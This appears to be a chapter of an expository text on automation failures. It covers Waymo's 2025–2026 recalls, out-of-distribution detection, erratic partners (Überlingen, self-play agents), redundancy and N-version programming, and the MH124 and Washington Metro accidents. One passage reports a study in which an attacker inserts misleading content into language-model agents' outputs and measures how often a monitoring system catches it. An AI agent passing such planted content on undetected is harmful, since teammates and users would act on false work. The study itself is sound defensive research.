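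Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, it narrowed the design range as a first remedy, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This was quick, and the cars did not have to judge water depth. But it works only as well as Waymo can predict floods, and people lose the service when they may badly want a ride. NHTSA later told the company that it still had to describe a final remedy.

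Closed freeway lanes were harder to handle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one incident on April 11 and five on April 19 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognise closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

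Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. From June 16 it installed software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. It began resuming freeway service on June 25.

Waymo cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Waymo reported eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 5, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

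California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The department cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite earlier corrective action, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Before lifting the ban, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. On November 19 it filed a new recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes, and another recall over officers directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company was still working on the closed-lane remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries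 from those incidents.

The incidents were clustered, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on each of two days in November. Independent errors would rarely cluster like this. The cars ran similar software and probably encountered similar cones, so a second Waymo arriving at a closure was not an independent check on the first. Waymo's low crash rate offers little reassurance here because its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

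### School buses

Waymo's cars also began driving past stopped school buses, because of a change in their software rather than in the streets. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long had features to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could then wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

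Waymo updated 3,067 vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the problem. The failure is best classed as a malfunction, because stopped school buses are common and different code would have kept the car waiting.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which adds that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

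Having more incidents after the fix than before it does not prove that the fix failed, because the later period was much longer. The first known incident came eight weeks before the update was finished, and the query opened roughly 35 school weeks after it. If cars had passed ten buses a week before the fix and two or three a week after it, there would have been 80 incidents before and about 88 after, even though the fix had cut the weekly rate by three quarters. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs the rate of incidents before and after it, preferably per encounter with a stopped school bus.

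At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. On January 12, 2026, in clear weather in Austin, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Better predictions about whether the car was blocking the bus would not have corrected the assistant's answer.

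### Repairing one condition at a time

Waymo's changes to its freeway driving software each addressed a specific failure. After cars missed ramp closure signs in April, the company worked on how well they detected closures. After cars drove between cones in May, it worked on how the software recognised construction zones and ranked them against other hazards. Cars were still entering closed lanes in the autumn, in what Waymo called unusual circumstances.

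Waymo's reports list 13 incidents before the June update and 11 in October and November. The update clearly didn't eliminate such incidents, but it may have made them much rarer. The reports don't give the number of freeway miles or closures, which would be needed to compare the rates before and after.

How well this approach works depends on how many kinds of rare condition there are. Suppose ten kinds each occur once in 2,000 trips, and 500 rarer kinds each occur once in 100,000. Each group accounts for 0.5% of trips. The more common kinds will tend to cause failures first, so the first ten repairs could remove half the problem. The next ten would remove only 2% of what was left. An early run of successful repairs is therefore weak evidence that the work is nearly finished.

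There is still a good case for fixing the software as new conditions appear. Waymo's June update reached every affected car within two weeks, whereas human drivers mostly have to learn about construction zones one at a time. But each update can break something that used to work, as the school-bus release did, so engineers have to retest old situations after every repair, as well as the one that prompted it.

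Removing a whole class of conditions from the design range is safer in the short run. When Waymo took its cars off freeways, it protected them from every kind of freeway closure, including kinds nobody had identified. It also gave up the ordinary freeway trips they could have driven without trouble.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

Automation that could recognise unfamiliar conditions could slow down, stop or ask for help before it failed. Researchers call recognising such conditions out-of-distribution detection, where the "distribution" is the spread of inputs in the training data. A typical detector scores how unusual each input is and flags those that score above a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold on familiar data, for example so that the detector flags 5% of familiar inputs.

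One way to detect unfamiliar images is to use the model's own confidence. A model that sorts images into categories gives each category a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If no category gets a high probability, the detector flags the image. However, the probabilities only compare the categories the model knows. Suppose a model knows "open lane" and "closed lane", and a strange scene gets scores of 8 and 2. The standard conversion gives "open lane" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or 99.8%, because it fits far better than "closed lane", but both may fit badly.

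Another approach measures how far an input lies from the training data. Take a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle in front, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Drivers leave longer gaps at higher speeds, so suppose the two have a correlation of ρ = 0.9 in the training data. For a speed x and a gap y, the squared distance from the average is

(x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

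A fast car with a long gap (x = 2, y = 2) is 2.1 units from the average, while one with a short gap (x = 2, y = −2) is 8.9 units away. Neither the speed nor the short gap is very unusual alone, but the detector can flag the combination.

Detectors for images apply the same idea to hundreds of features inside a neural network. They miss an unfamiliar scene if those features don't capture what is unusual about it. For example, a closed lane with widely spaced cones may have nearly the same features as an open lane. Engineers can also train several models and flag inputs for which their outputs differ, but models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

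A threshold that works in one place can also fail in another. One of the radar methods in the forest study corrected its map whenever it recognised a place it had visited before, and accepted any match that passed a fixed threshold. On the paved loop near buildings, this reduced the error by 3.6 percentage points. On the other 48 runs it accepted 9,860 matches, nearly all false, and the average error across the six routes rose by 44.2 points. DROID-SLAM also found thousands of false matches, but its network gave each match a confidence weight, and the false matches did little damage.

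Even a good detector can interrupt many ordinary runs. Suppose the machine that meets rare conditions in 1% of its use had a detector that flagged 90% of rare conditions and 5% of ordinary ones. Over 100,000 runs, the detector would interrupt 5,850, of which 4,950 would be in ordinary conditions. If the machine stopped safely each time, failures in the remaining runs would fall from 299 to 114. That assumes the rare cases the detector misses are no harder for the machine than the ones it catches. If the machine failed in all 100 missed cases, because the same conditions caused both the detector and the machine to fail, 194 failures would remain. The interruptions matter too, since a car that pulls over in ordinary traffic doesn't get its passengers where they need to go.

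A correct detection also has to lead to the right action. The Waymo car in the flood detected the water and drove into it slowly. The Waymo car in Austin stopped for the school bus and requested help, but received the wrong answer.

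## Erratic partners

The Waymo car in Austin drove past the school bus because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The assistant was the car's partner. A partner is an agent whose action determines whether the automation's own action is right. Pilots, operators, other drivers and other programs are also partners. A partner does not have to cooperate with the automation or even know that it exists.

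Automation must rely on assumptions about what its partners will do. An automated car that enters a junction on a green light relies on drivers facing a red light to stop. If one doesn't, the car can fail even with clear sensor readings, good weather and no fault in its code.

### Why partners do the unexpected

Some departures from expected behavior are random errors. A driver who always means to stop at red lights occasionally looks away and misses one. The automation can handle such errors much like noise, by leaving a margin or waiting for a second piece of evidence, such as the other car slowing down.

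Other partners behave consistently but follow a different convention. In some places drivers flash their headlights to let another car go first, and in others to warn that they are coming through. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a Californian example called a traffic break, in which a highway patrol car zigzags across all the lanes with its lights on to hold back the traffic behind it. Hogan had never heard of this before moving to California and found it confusing, but slowed down and stayed behind the police. In November, a Waymo tried to pass patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Automation can learn such conventions because they are consistent, but only after its makers find out that they exist.

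Partners also adapt to the automation. Drivers who learn that a driverless taxi always brakes for them may start cutting in front of it, and an operator may stop watching a machine that hardly ever fails. The automation has then made data on their earlier behavior out of date.

Finally, a partner may want the automation to fail. Attackers look for when a system is weakest, so past frequencies are a poor guide to what they will do, and security engineers treat attacks as a separate problem.

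Engineers can often work out why drivers behave unexpectedly by looking at which drivers do it and when. If nearly every driver in one city does the same odd thing, it is probably a local convention. If the behavior became more common after the automated taxis arrived, drivers are probably adapting to them.

### Why a partner is not like the weather

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, lists other vehicles, pedestrians and the weather as things that a self-driving car cannot control. Unlike the weather, other drivers may react to what the car does, for example by speeding up because it slows down. An agent therefore has to anticipate how others will respond to its actions, as Sifakis points out.

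An automated system and the people around it each predict what the other will do, and both can be wrong even when their predictions are reasonable given what the other has just done. Suppose a driverless car creeps forward at a junction to get a better view. A driver on the cross street thinks it is about to go, and brakes. The car's software classifies the braking as yielding and starts to pull out, just as the driver decides that the car is hesitating and sets off again.

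If each side misjudged the other in 1% of encounters and the errors were independent, both would make a mistake in about 1 of every 10,000 encounters. But if one side's mistake usually caused the other's, both could make a mistake in nearly 1 of every 100.

This also makes partners harder to test for. Engineers can record a foggy drive and check how new software would have interpreted the same images. A recording of traffic is less useful because the drivers in it were responding to what the car did at the time, and they won't react if the new software brakes earlier.

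### When to go first

Suppose a driverless car and another car reach a narrow gap together. Going first saves the driverless car 5 seconds if the other driver yields. If the other driver doesn't yield, the cars collide, at a cost equivalent to 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. If p is the chance that the other driver does not yield, going first is worth it only if

(1 − p) × 5 > p × 10,000

So p must be below 5/10,005, or about 0.05%. This rule has the same form as the one for setting an alarm threshold, except that the small loss from waiting replaces the loss from a false alarm.

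Even one driver in 1,000 failing to yield is too many, because over 1,000 encounters, going first would save 4,995 seconds and lose 10,000. Engineers would have to watch about 6,000 comparable drivers yield without exception to show, by the rule of three, that p is below the limit. The car waits because they will rarely have that much evidence about a driver who is edging forward or a cyclist who is looking the other way.

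In a steady stream of traffic, the car then faces the same choice with each new driver. Suppose a driver arrives every 5 seconds and only 1 in 20 yields clearly enough to bring p below 0.05%. The car will wait 100 seconds on average, while a queue builds up behind it. If its software counted all 100 seconds as time lost by waiting, going first would be worth it whenever p was below 100/10,100, or about 1%. The best limit is between 0.05% and 1%, because a car that accepts more gaps waits less. Impatient human drivers make a similar adjustment without calculating it. A company may be reluctant to program this adjustment, since it means knowingly accepting a higher risk of a crash to save time.

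A remote assistant can help a stalled car, but this works badly when many cars stall at once, as Waymo found when stalled cars overwhelmed its staff during a blackout.

The same calculation explains why people exploit cautious cars. Suppose the other driver also stands to gain 5 seconds or lose 10,000. If the driverless car fails to yield 1% of the time, pushing in gains about 5 seconds on average but loses 100, so the driver should wait. If the car always yields, pushing in gains 5 seconds at no risk.

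Drivers who learn that a self-driving taxi will stop for them will push in more often, which makes the taxi more cautious still. Suppose that at first only 1 driver in 10,000 fails to yield, so the taxi can safely go first. If the figure rises to 1 in 100 as drivers get to know the taxis, the taxi has to wait at every encounter, and more drivers learn that they needn't yield to it. Designers can try to prevent this by making the taxi signal early that it is about to go, for example by edging forward while it can still stop, but that won't work on drivers who know that it will stop.

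### The Überlingen collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby traffic. If a collision threatens, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend, and each instruction is correct only if the other crew follows theirs.

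*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute. A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were both flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both, working alone while a colleague rested.

Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS announced "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits. Seven seconds later the controller, who had noticed the conflict too late, told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. Thirty-six seconds before the collision, just as they were starting to descend, their TCAS instructed them to climb. At the same moment the Boeing's TCAS instructed its pilots to descend, and they began to do so about two seconds later.

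The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller had received no acknowledgement, so he repeated his instruction and added that the other aircraft was at two o'clock, to their right. It was on their left. Meanwhile the Boeing crew received a TCAS instruction to descend faster, and they did. Thirteen seconds before the collision, they reported to Zurich that they were making a TCAS descent. Five seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS called for a faster climb, but the Tupolev was still descending when the two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

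A later simulation showed that the aircraft would have passed at a safe vertical distance if both crews had followed their first TCAS instructions. The controller's instruction might also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller. The TCAS advice depended on the Tupolev climbing, and the controller's instruction depended on the Boeing staying level. Neither TCAS nor the controller had information about the other's instructions.

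The Tupolev crew discussed the contradiction and carried on descending, so their departure looks more like a difference in convention than a random slip. BFU found that the rules on TCAS were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, ambiguous international rules had led national regulators and equipment manufacturers to interpret the required response differently. But the investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, wrote that TCAS's design allowed for only one procedure after an instruction to climb or descend, which was to follow it, even if that meant disobeying air traffic control.

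Russia objected that the Tupolev's crew could not have followed TCAS. By the time the controller mentioned traffic at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev had descended to 35,500, so climbing would have seemed to take it towards the other aircraft. This may explain why the crew kept descending, but not why they disregarded the first instruction to climb, which came about 15 seconds earlier. Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew were on the same radio frequency and could have heard the controller telling the Tupolev to descend. That is fair, but to use this information the Boeing's pilots would have had to work out in a few seconds that their own TCAS depended on the other crew, who were not following theirs.

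Version 7.1 of the TCAS software is better than earlier versions at detecting when one aircraft is moving against its instructions and reversing the advice to the other. It therefore depends less on both crews following their instructions.

### An officer's hand signal

Automation can also fail when its partner behaves properly, as Waymo's second recall of November 2026 shows. The recall covered the company's whole driverless fleet because the cars might not stay stopped after a police hand signal, according to Rivers. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer, Claims Journal reports. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

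A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing bus will usually assume that the officer is still there and the instruction still applies. A car needs to remember the instruction too, but it can't wait forever, because the officer may have left and the car would then block the junction for no reason. Its designers have to decide what counts as the end of an instruction.

The officer did only what a driver should expect, and the remedy was new software. Waymo's specification presumably required the cars to stay stopped until an officer released them. If so, the failure was a malfunction, like the earlier school-bus failures that Waymo's own software caused.

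In another Waymo crash, the automated car was the erratic partner from the other driver's point of view. In a report submitted to NHTSA (2026), Waymo described a collision in Austin in May at a junction where police were directing traffic. The Waymo stopped, waited for cross traffic to clear and entered the junction. An officer had directed another driver to enter, and the two cars collided, with the Waymo travelling at 8 miles an hour. Nobody reported an injury. Waymo's account doesn't include what the officers had signalled to its car, so it is unclear whether the software misread them. Either way, the other driver was relying on the police to hold back everyone else.

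### Training with copies

Developers can unintentionally train an AI agent so that every unfamiliar partner seems erratic to it. One way to train an agent for a cooperative task is self-play, where it practises for millions of rounds with copies of itself. The copies settle on conventions that work perfectly between them but nobody else knows.

In 2020 Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer, Alex Peysakhovich and Jakob Foerster illustrated the problem with a game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they win 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together can settle on any of the nine and win 1 point every time. But two agents from separate training runs have probably settled on different levers. If each run picks one of the nine at random, only one pair in nine matches, and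 the average score is 0.11 points. Two strangers would do much better to choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one with a different payoff.

The researchers then studied Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and help one another with a limited number of hints. Their self-play agents averaged about 24 out of 25 points with the partners they had trained with, but only about 2.5 with agents from separate runs of the same training method. With human partners, a self-play agent averaged about 9.

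To fix this, they shuffled the colours of the cards differently for each agent during training. A private code such as "a hint about red means discard your oldest card" then stopped working, so the agents had to find conventions that didn't depend on arbitrary labels. An agent trained this way averaged about 16 when playing with people. Only 20 people took part, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the improvement is large. The following year, DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play a cooperative cooking game alongside varied partners, including half-trained ones that played badly. People scored higher with these agents than with self-play agents, and preferred them.

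Both remedies prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners by making its training partners less predictable. But an agent that can't rely on a private code also loses any advantage that code gave it.

### AI teams with faulty members

Agents built on language models learn many human conventions from text, but a team of them still depends on every member doing its part. Suppose a task needs five agents and each has a 20% chance of shutting down before it finishes. If the failures are independent, the team succeeds 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the team can replace each agent once, with a substitute that has the same chance of shutting down, each role's chance of failing drops to 4%, and the team succeeds 82% of the time.

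In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) tested how much replacing failing agents helps. Their system attaches a checking program to every agent. If an agent takes too long to respond or repeatedly fails a review of its work, another program replaces it. The researchers shut down agents at random, scrambled their instructions, or scrambled their outputs before other agents received them. They compared their system with a single agent, an established team design called MetaGPT, and C+I, a team with extra agents that find and correct errors. All used gpt-4.1-mini, a small language model from 2025.

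These were the success rates on a set of tasks that involved building software with a graphical interface, averaged over three trials.

| System | No faults | Agents shut down | Instructions scrambled | Outputs scrambled | All three faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 66% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 4% |
| MetaGPT | 71% | 7% | 22% | 23% | 0% |
| C+I | 68% | 4% | 19% | 47% | 2% |
| MA-Mesh | 75% | 71% | 65% | 68% | 66% |

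The four systems performed about equally well without faults, so an ordinary test would have revealed little about how differently they cope with a faulty member. An agent that shuts down has malfunctioned, but to its teammates it is an erratic partner, and the team can fail even when the teammates' own software works correctly.

C+I's extra agents caught 86% of scrambled outputs, compared with 82% for MA-Mesh, but the C+I team still completed fewer tasks. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to C+I flagging outputs that were damaged but still usable. C+I also had no way to replace a missing agent. On a separate set of website-building tasks with all three faults, MA-Mesh succeeded 50% of the time. Its success rate fell to 18% without the reviews, 4% without agent replacement, and 0% without either.

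Random scrambling is probably easier to detect than a believable mistake. When the researchers had an attacker insert misleading content into agents' outputs instead, MA-Mesh detected 56% of the affected outputs, and its success rate on the graphical-interface tasks fell to 52%. A teammate that followed a different convention might be just as hard to detect, since its work would look sensible. The test also assumed that the programs doing the checking and replacing never failed.

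People working with a faulty AI teammate may not be able to replace it. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues in which teams of three photographed targets with a simulated drone. One member was secretly a person playing an AI, who sometimes pretended to misunderstand requests. At other times, part of a display failed and the team lost information about locations.

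The two real participants handled the display failures well by telling each other whatever the display no longer showed. They had more trouble with the supposed AI. Only repeating the request until it complied worked, and many teams gave up and moved on without the photograph. Some participants thought the mistake must be theirs, because they were new to the task and expected an AI to know better.

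## Malfunctions

Some displays in the drone experiment stopped showing locations. This was a malfunction, because the displays no longer did what their specification required. A malfunction like this comes from a defect, such as a broken part or faulty code, which engineers have to find before they can repair it. Such a defect can be there for years before anything goes wrong.

### Fault, error and failure

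Computer engineers distinguish faults, errors and failures, which *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, describes as the three threats to a dependable system. A fault is a defect, such as a cracked sensor or a wrong letter in a line of code. An error is the incorrect state that the fault produces inside the system, such as a false value in memory. A failure is incorrect service that reaches the user. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie describes a chain in which a fault, once activated, produces an error, the error spreads until it causes a failure, and the failure can then act as a fault in another system.

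Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe a fault in a student's program for analysing radar echoes. In a line that needed the coordinates of three points, the student typed y[i] instead of y[j]. Whenever the line ran, this fault could produce an error by making the program use a point that was not in the data. The error usually did not affect the output, and the program failed on only 1,297 of a million test cases.

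Hardware wears out or breaks unpredictably, and two copies of the same part usually fail at different times. Some hardware faults are temporary. In 2025, for example, Airbus suspected that radiation had flipped a bit in an aircraft's computer. Software, by contrast, doesn't wear out. A software fault is present from the day the programmer writes it, and the same trigger produces the same error each time. Every copy of the program contains the fault, so a spare computer running the same program offers no protection against it.

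Software faults can look random if the trigger is hard to recognise. One student's program never set a result on one of its paths, so it returned whatever was already in the memory where the result should have been. The answer was sometimes acceptable and sometimes wrong.

### Loud and silent failures

A failure is loud if people or other machines can easily detect it, as when a screen goes black or a program stops with an error message. It is silent if the output looks normal but is wrong. Silent failures are usually more dangerous because nobody switches to a backup. An AI agent can retry a search tool that returns an error message, but if the tool returns a plausible wrong answer, the agent may base an hour's work on it.

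Comparing the outputs of two systems can reveal a silent failure. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 ran two different programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and the crew could land safely without it. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the results differed.

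If each program is wrong 1% of the time and the two fail independently, at least one is wrong about 2% of the time, but both are wrong only 0.01% of the time. Stopping when their outputs disagree therefore replaces a 1% chance of a silent failure with about a 2% chance of a stop and at most a 0.01% chance of a silent failure. That is a good trade on a railway, where a red light is safe. It is less attractive for a system that an aircraft needs to stay in the air, because the comparison doesn't reveal which program is right.

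### What redundancy buys

With three channels, each a complete set of equipment for the task, the system can take a majority vote and carry on. It fails only if at least two channels fail. If each fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the probability of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

When p is 0.01, this comes to 0.0003, so a system of three mediocre channels fails about one thirtieth as often as a single channel.

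The improvement is much smaller if some failures have a common cause, such as a power cut, a flood, or an input that triggers the same fault in every copy of a program, which disables several supposedly independent parts together. Suppose a tenth of each channel's failures come from an event that disables all the channels. That event then has a probability of 0.001. Each channel fails for its own reasons with a probability of 0.009, so the probability of two or more separate failures is about 0.00024. The total is about 0.0012, four times the figure for independent channels, and the common cause accounts for four fifths of it.

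| Channels | Chance of failure if channels are independent | Chance of failure if a tenth of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Three, majority vote | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 |
| Five, majority vote | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Going from three channels to five makes a system thirty times as reliable if the channels fail independently, but it hardly helps if some failures have a common cause. Designers would do better to keep three channels and halve the share of common-cause failures, which would cut the risk to about 1 in 1,300. For example, they could give each channel its own power supply or buy the sensors from different manufacturers.

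Redundancy can also hide the need for a repair. If a system uses three independent channels, each with a 1% chance of failure, and one dies without being replaced, the other two must both work for the majority vote to be correct. The system's chance of failure rises from 0.03% to about 2%, which is worse than with one good channel, yet users notice nothing until another channel fails.

### Can separate programmers make independent mistakes?

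Three computers running the same program share its faults. Chen and Avizienis proposed a remedy called N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification and a vote among the versions' outputs decides the result. If the teams' mistakes were independent, software could benefit from redundancy as much as hardware does.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a test of that assumption. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. Each program checked radar data against 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared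 their outputs with a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If they had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases, but this happened in 1,255. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

The students seem to have found the same parts of the problem difficult. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student left out 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all occurred at both universities, so one teacher's influence probably doesn't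 explain them.

Avizienis and three of his former students disputed the result for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the students who wrote the programs had followed a "casual programming process", that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. Avizienis expected that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In a study at UCLA, his own university, programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of them was identical.

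Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because a vote goes wrong whenever most of the programs fail together. In their own experiment, apparently unrelated faults had made programs fail on the same input. The UCLA researchers had not tested for independence, and their 64-page specification had prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. The strongest reply came from *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs. Its programmers worked in much the same way as those at UCLA, and one of the critics took part in the research, but the study also found that failures were not independent.

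The critics rightly noted that small student programs may be a poor guide to professional software. But Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for their problem, and they said that voting might still be useful. In their experiment, groups of three programs failed in about 0.004% of cases, making them about 17 times as reliable as single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have been more than 600 times as reliable.

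In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Across a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. Writing the programs in different languages didn't prevent shared failures. Of 146 pairs of programs in different languages that each failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

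Majority voting among three of the AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting that program, and voting did little about the mistakes that many programs shared.

Two programs that never fail together in tests may still not be independent enough for an airliner, where the usual target is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If the programs were independent and each failed once in 100,000 hours, they would meet the target, since they would fail together once in ten billion hours. But to confirm this by testing, engineers would need about three billion hours without a joint failure, by the rule of three, which would take one pair of programs about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in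 *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at this level.

### Malaysia Airlines flight 124

On August 1, 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 left Perth for Kuala Lumpur. Much of its flight data came from a unit with six accelerometers, which measure changes in motion. The unit's software could detect a failed accelerometer and stop using it. According to *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), a report by Australia's transport safety investigators, the ATSB, the problem behind the upset began four years before the flight.

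In June 2001, accelerometer number 5 failed. Most failed accelerometers read zero, but this one gave high readings. The software excluded it, and the unit kept using the others. The airline did not have to replace the unit, because the unit's makers had included spare parts so that airlines could postpone repairs. Boeing described replacing it at that stage as an economic decision, not a safety one.

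The aircraft recorded the fault in a maintenance memory, but the unit's software didn't check that memory when it started up. After a restart, the software no longer recognised accelerometer number 5 as faulty. This did no harm until accelerometer number 6 failed as the aircraft climbed through about 36,500 feet. The software correctly excluded number 6 but brought number 5 back into the calculations for flight control. The unit then sent out false acceleration values in all three directions, labelled as valid.

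With the autopilot on, the nose rose to about 18 degrees and the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, while its speed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilots' displays indicated that the aircraft was close to flying both too fast and too slowly. The captain disconnected the autopilot, and the crew returned to Perth and landed safely.

An independent check made the upset less severe. The flight computer compared the main unit's acceleration readings with those from a separate backup unit and limited the extreme values. Boeing had kept this comparison even though its early analysis and tests had indicated that the main unit could not produce such false data.

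Testers had checked the software against its requirements, but the requirements didn't cover this sequence of events. No test combined all three events: one accelerometer failing with high readings, a restart, and a second accelerometer failing. Even two failed accelerometers were usually harmless. The manufacturer found four other units of the same type in which two had failed, and none had sent out false data.

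The software fault had been in every version, but other functions in one early version happened to suppress it until an update in December 1998 changed them. After the flight, American regulators ordered airlines to reinstall the early version, and the manufacturer later issued a corrected version.

Johnson and Holloway, who studied the flight, warn that fault-tolerant software can be dangerous when it masks failures. The unit worked so well with one broken accelerometer that the airline had little reason to replace the part. Replacing it or correcting the code would have prevented the upset.

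### The Washington Metro collision

The Washington Metro divides its track into sections and sends an electrical signal through the rails of each. A train's wheels divert the signal before it reaches the receiver, so the control system treats a missing signal as a train. This design is cautious about broken wires, which also register as trains and stop traffic, but a stray signal can make an occupied section appear empty.

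On June 22, 2009, a Washington Metrorail train hit a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the moving train's operator. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the control system was no longer detecting the stopped train. A module that fed the signal into the rails was also producing an unwanted oscillation. This travelled through the metal equipment rack to the receiver, which registered it as the signal for empty track.

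Five days earlier, a crew had replaced a part of the circuit and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to make it work. At that setting, the stray signal was strong enough to hide a train. The section then detected almost none of the trains that passed. Each one stopped receiving speed commands and began to slow down, but it coasted into the next section, which detected it and sent it speed commands again.

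On the day of the crash, train 214 was close behind another train. Its operator was driving by hand and entered the faulty section at about 25 miles an hour, below the permitted 45. When the speed commands stopped, the train came to rest entirely inside the section. The control system had also stopped train 112 behind train 214, but 39 seconds later it treated the track ahead as clear and commanded 55 miles an hour. The operator of train 112 applied the emergency brake too late to prevent the crash.

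The collision resulted from a malfunction rather than noise, because the stray signal hid train after train at the same place. On another section near Fort Totten with a similar problem, changing individual parts hadn't helped, but the system stopped missing trains after the Metro replaced the modules. The Metro later tested 1,482 track circuits and found stray signals of the Fort Totten type in 82, including eight where the signals were strong enough to require correction.

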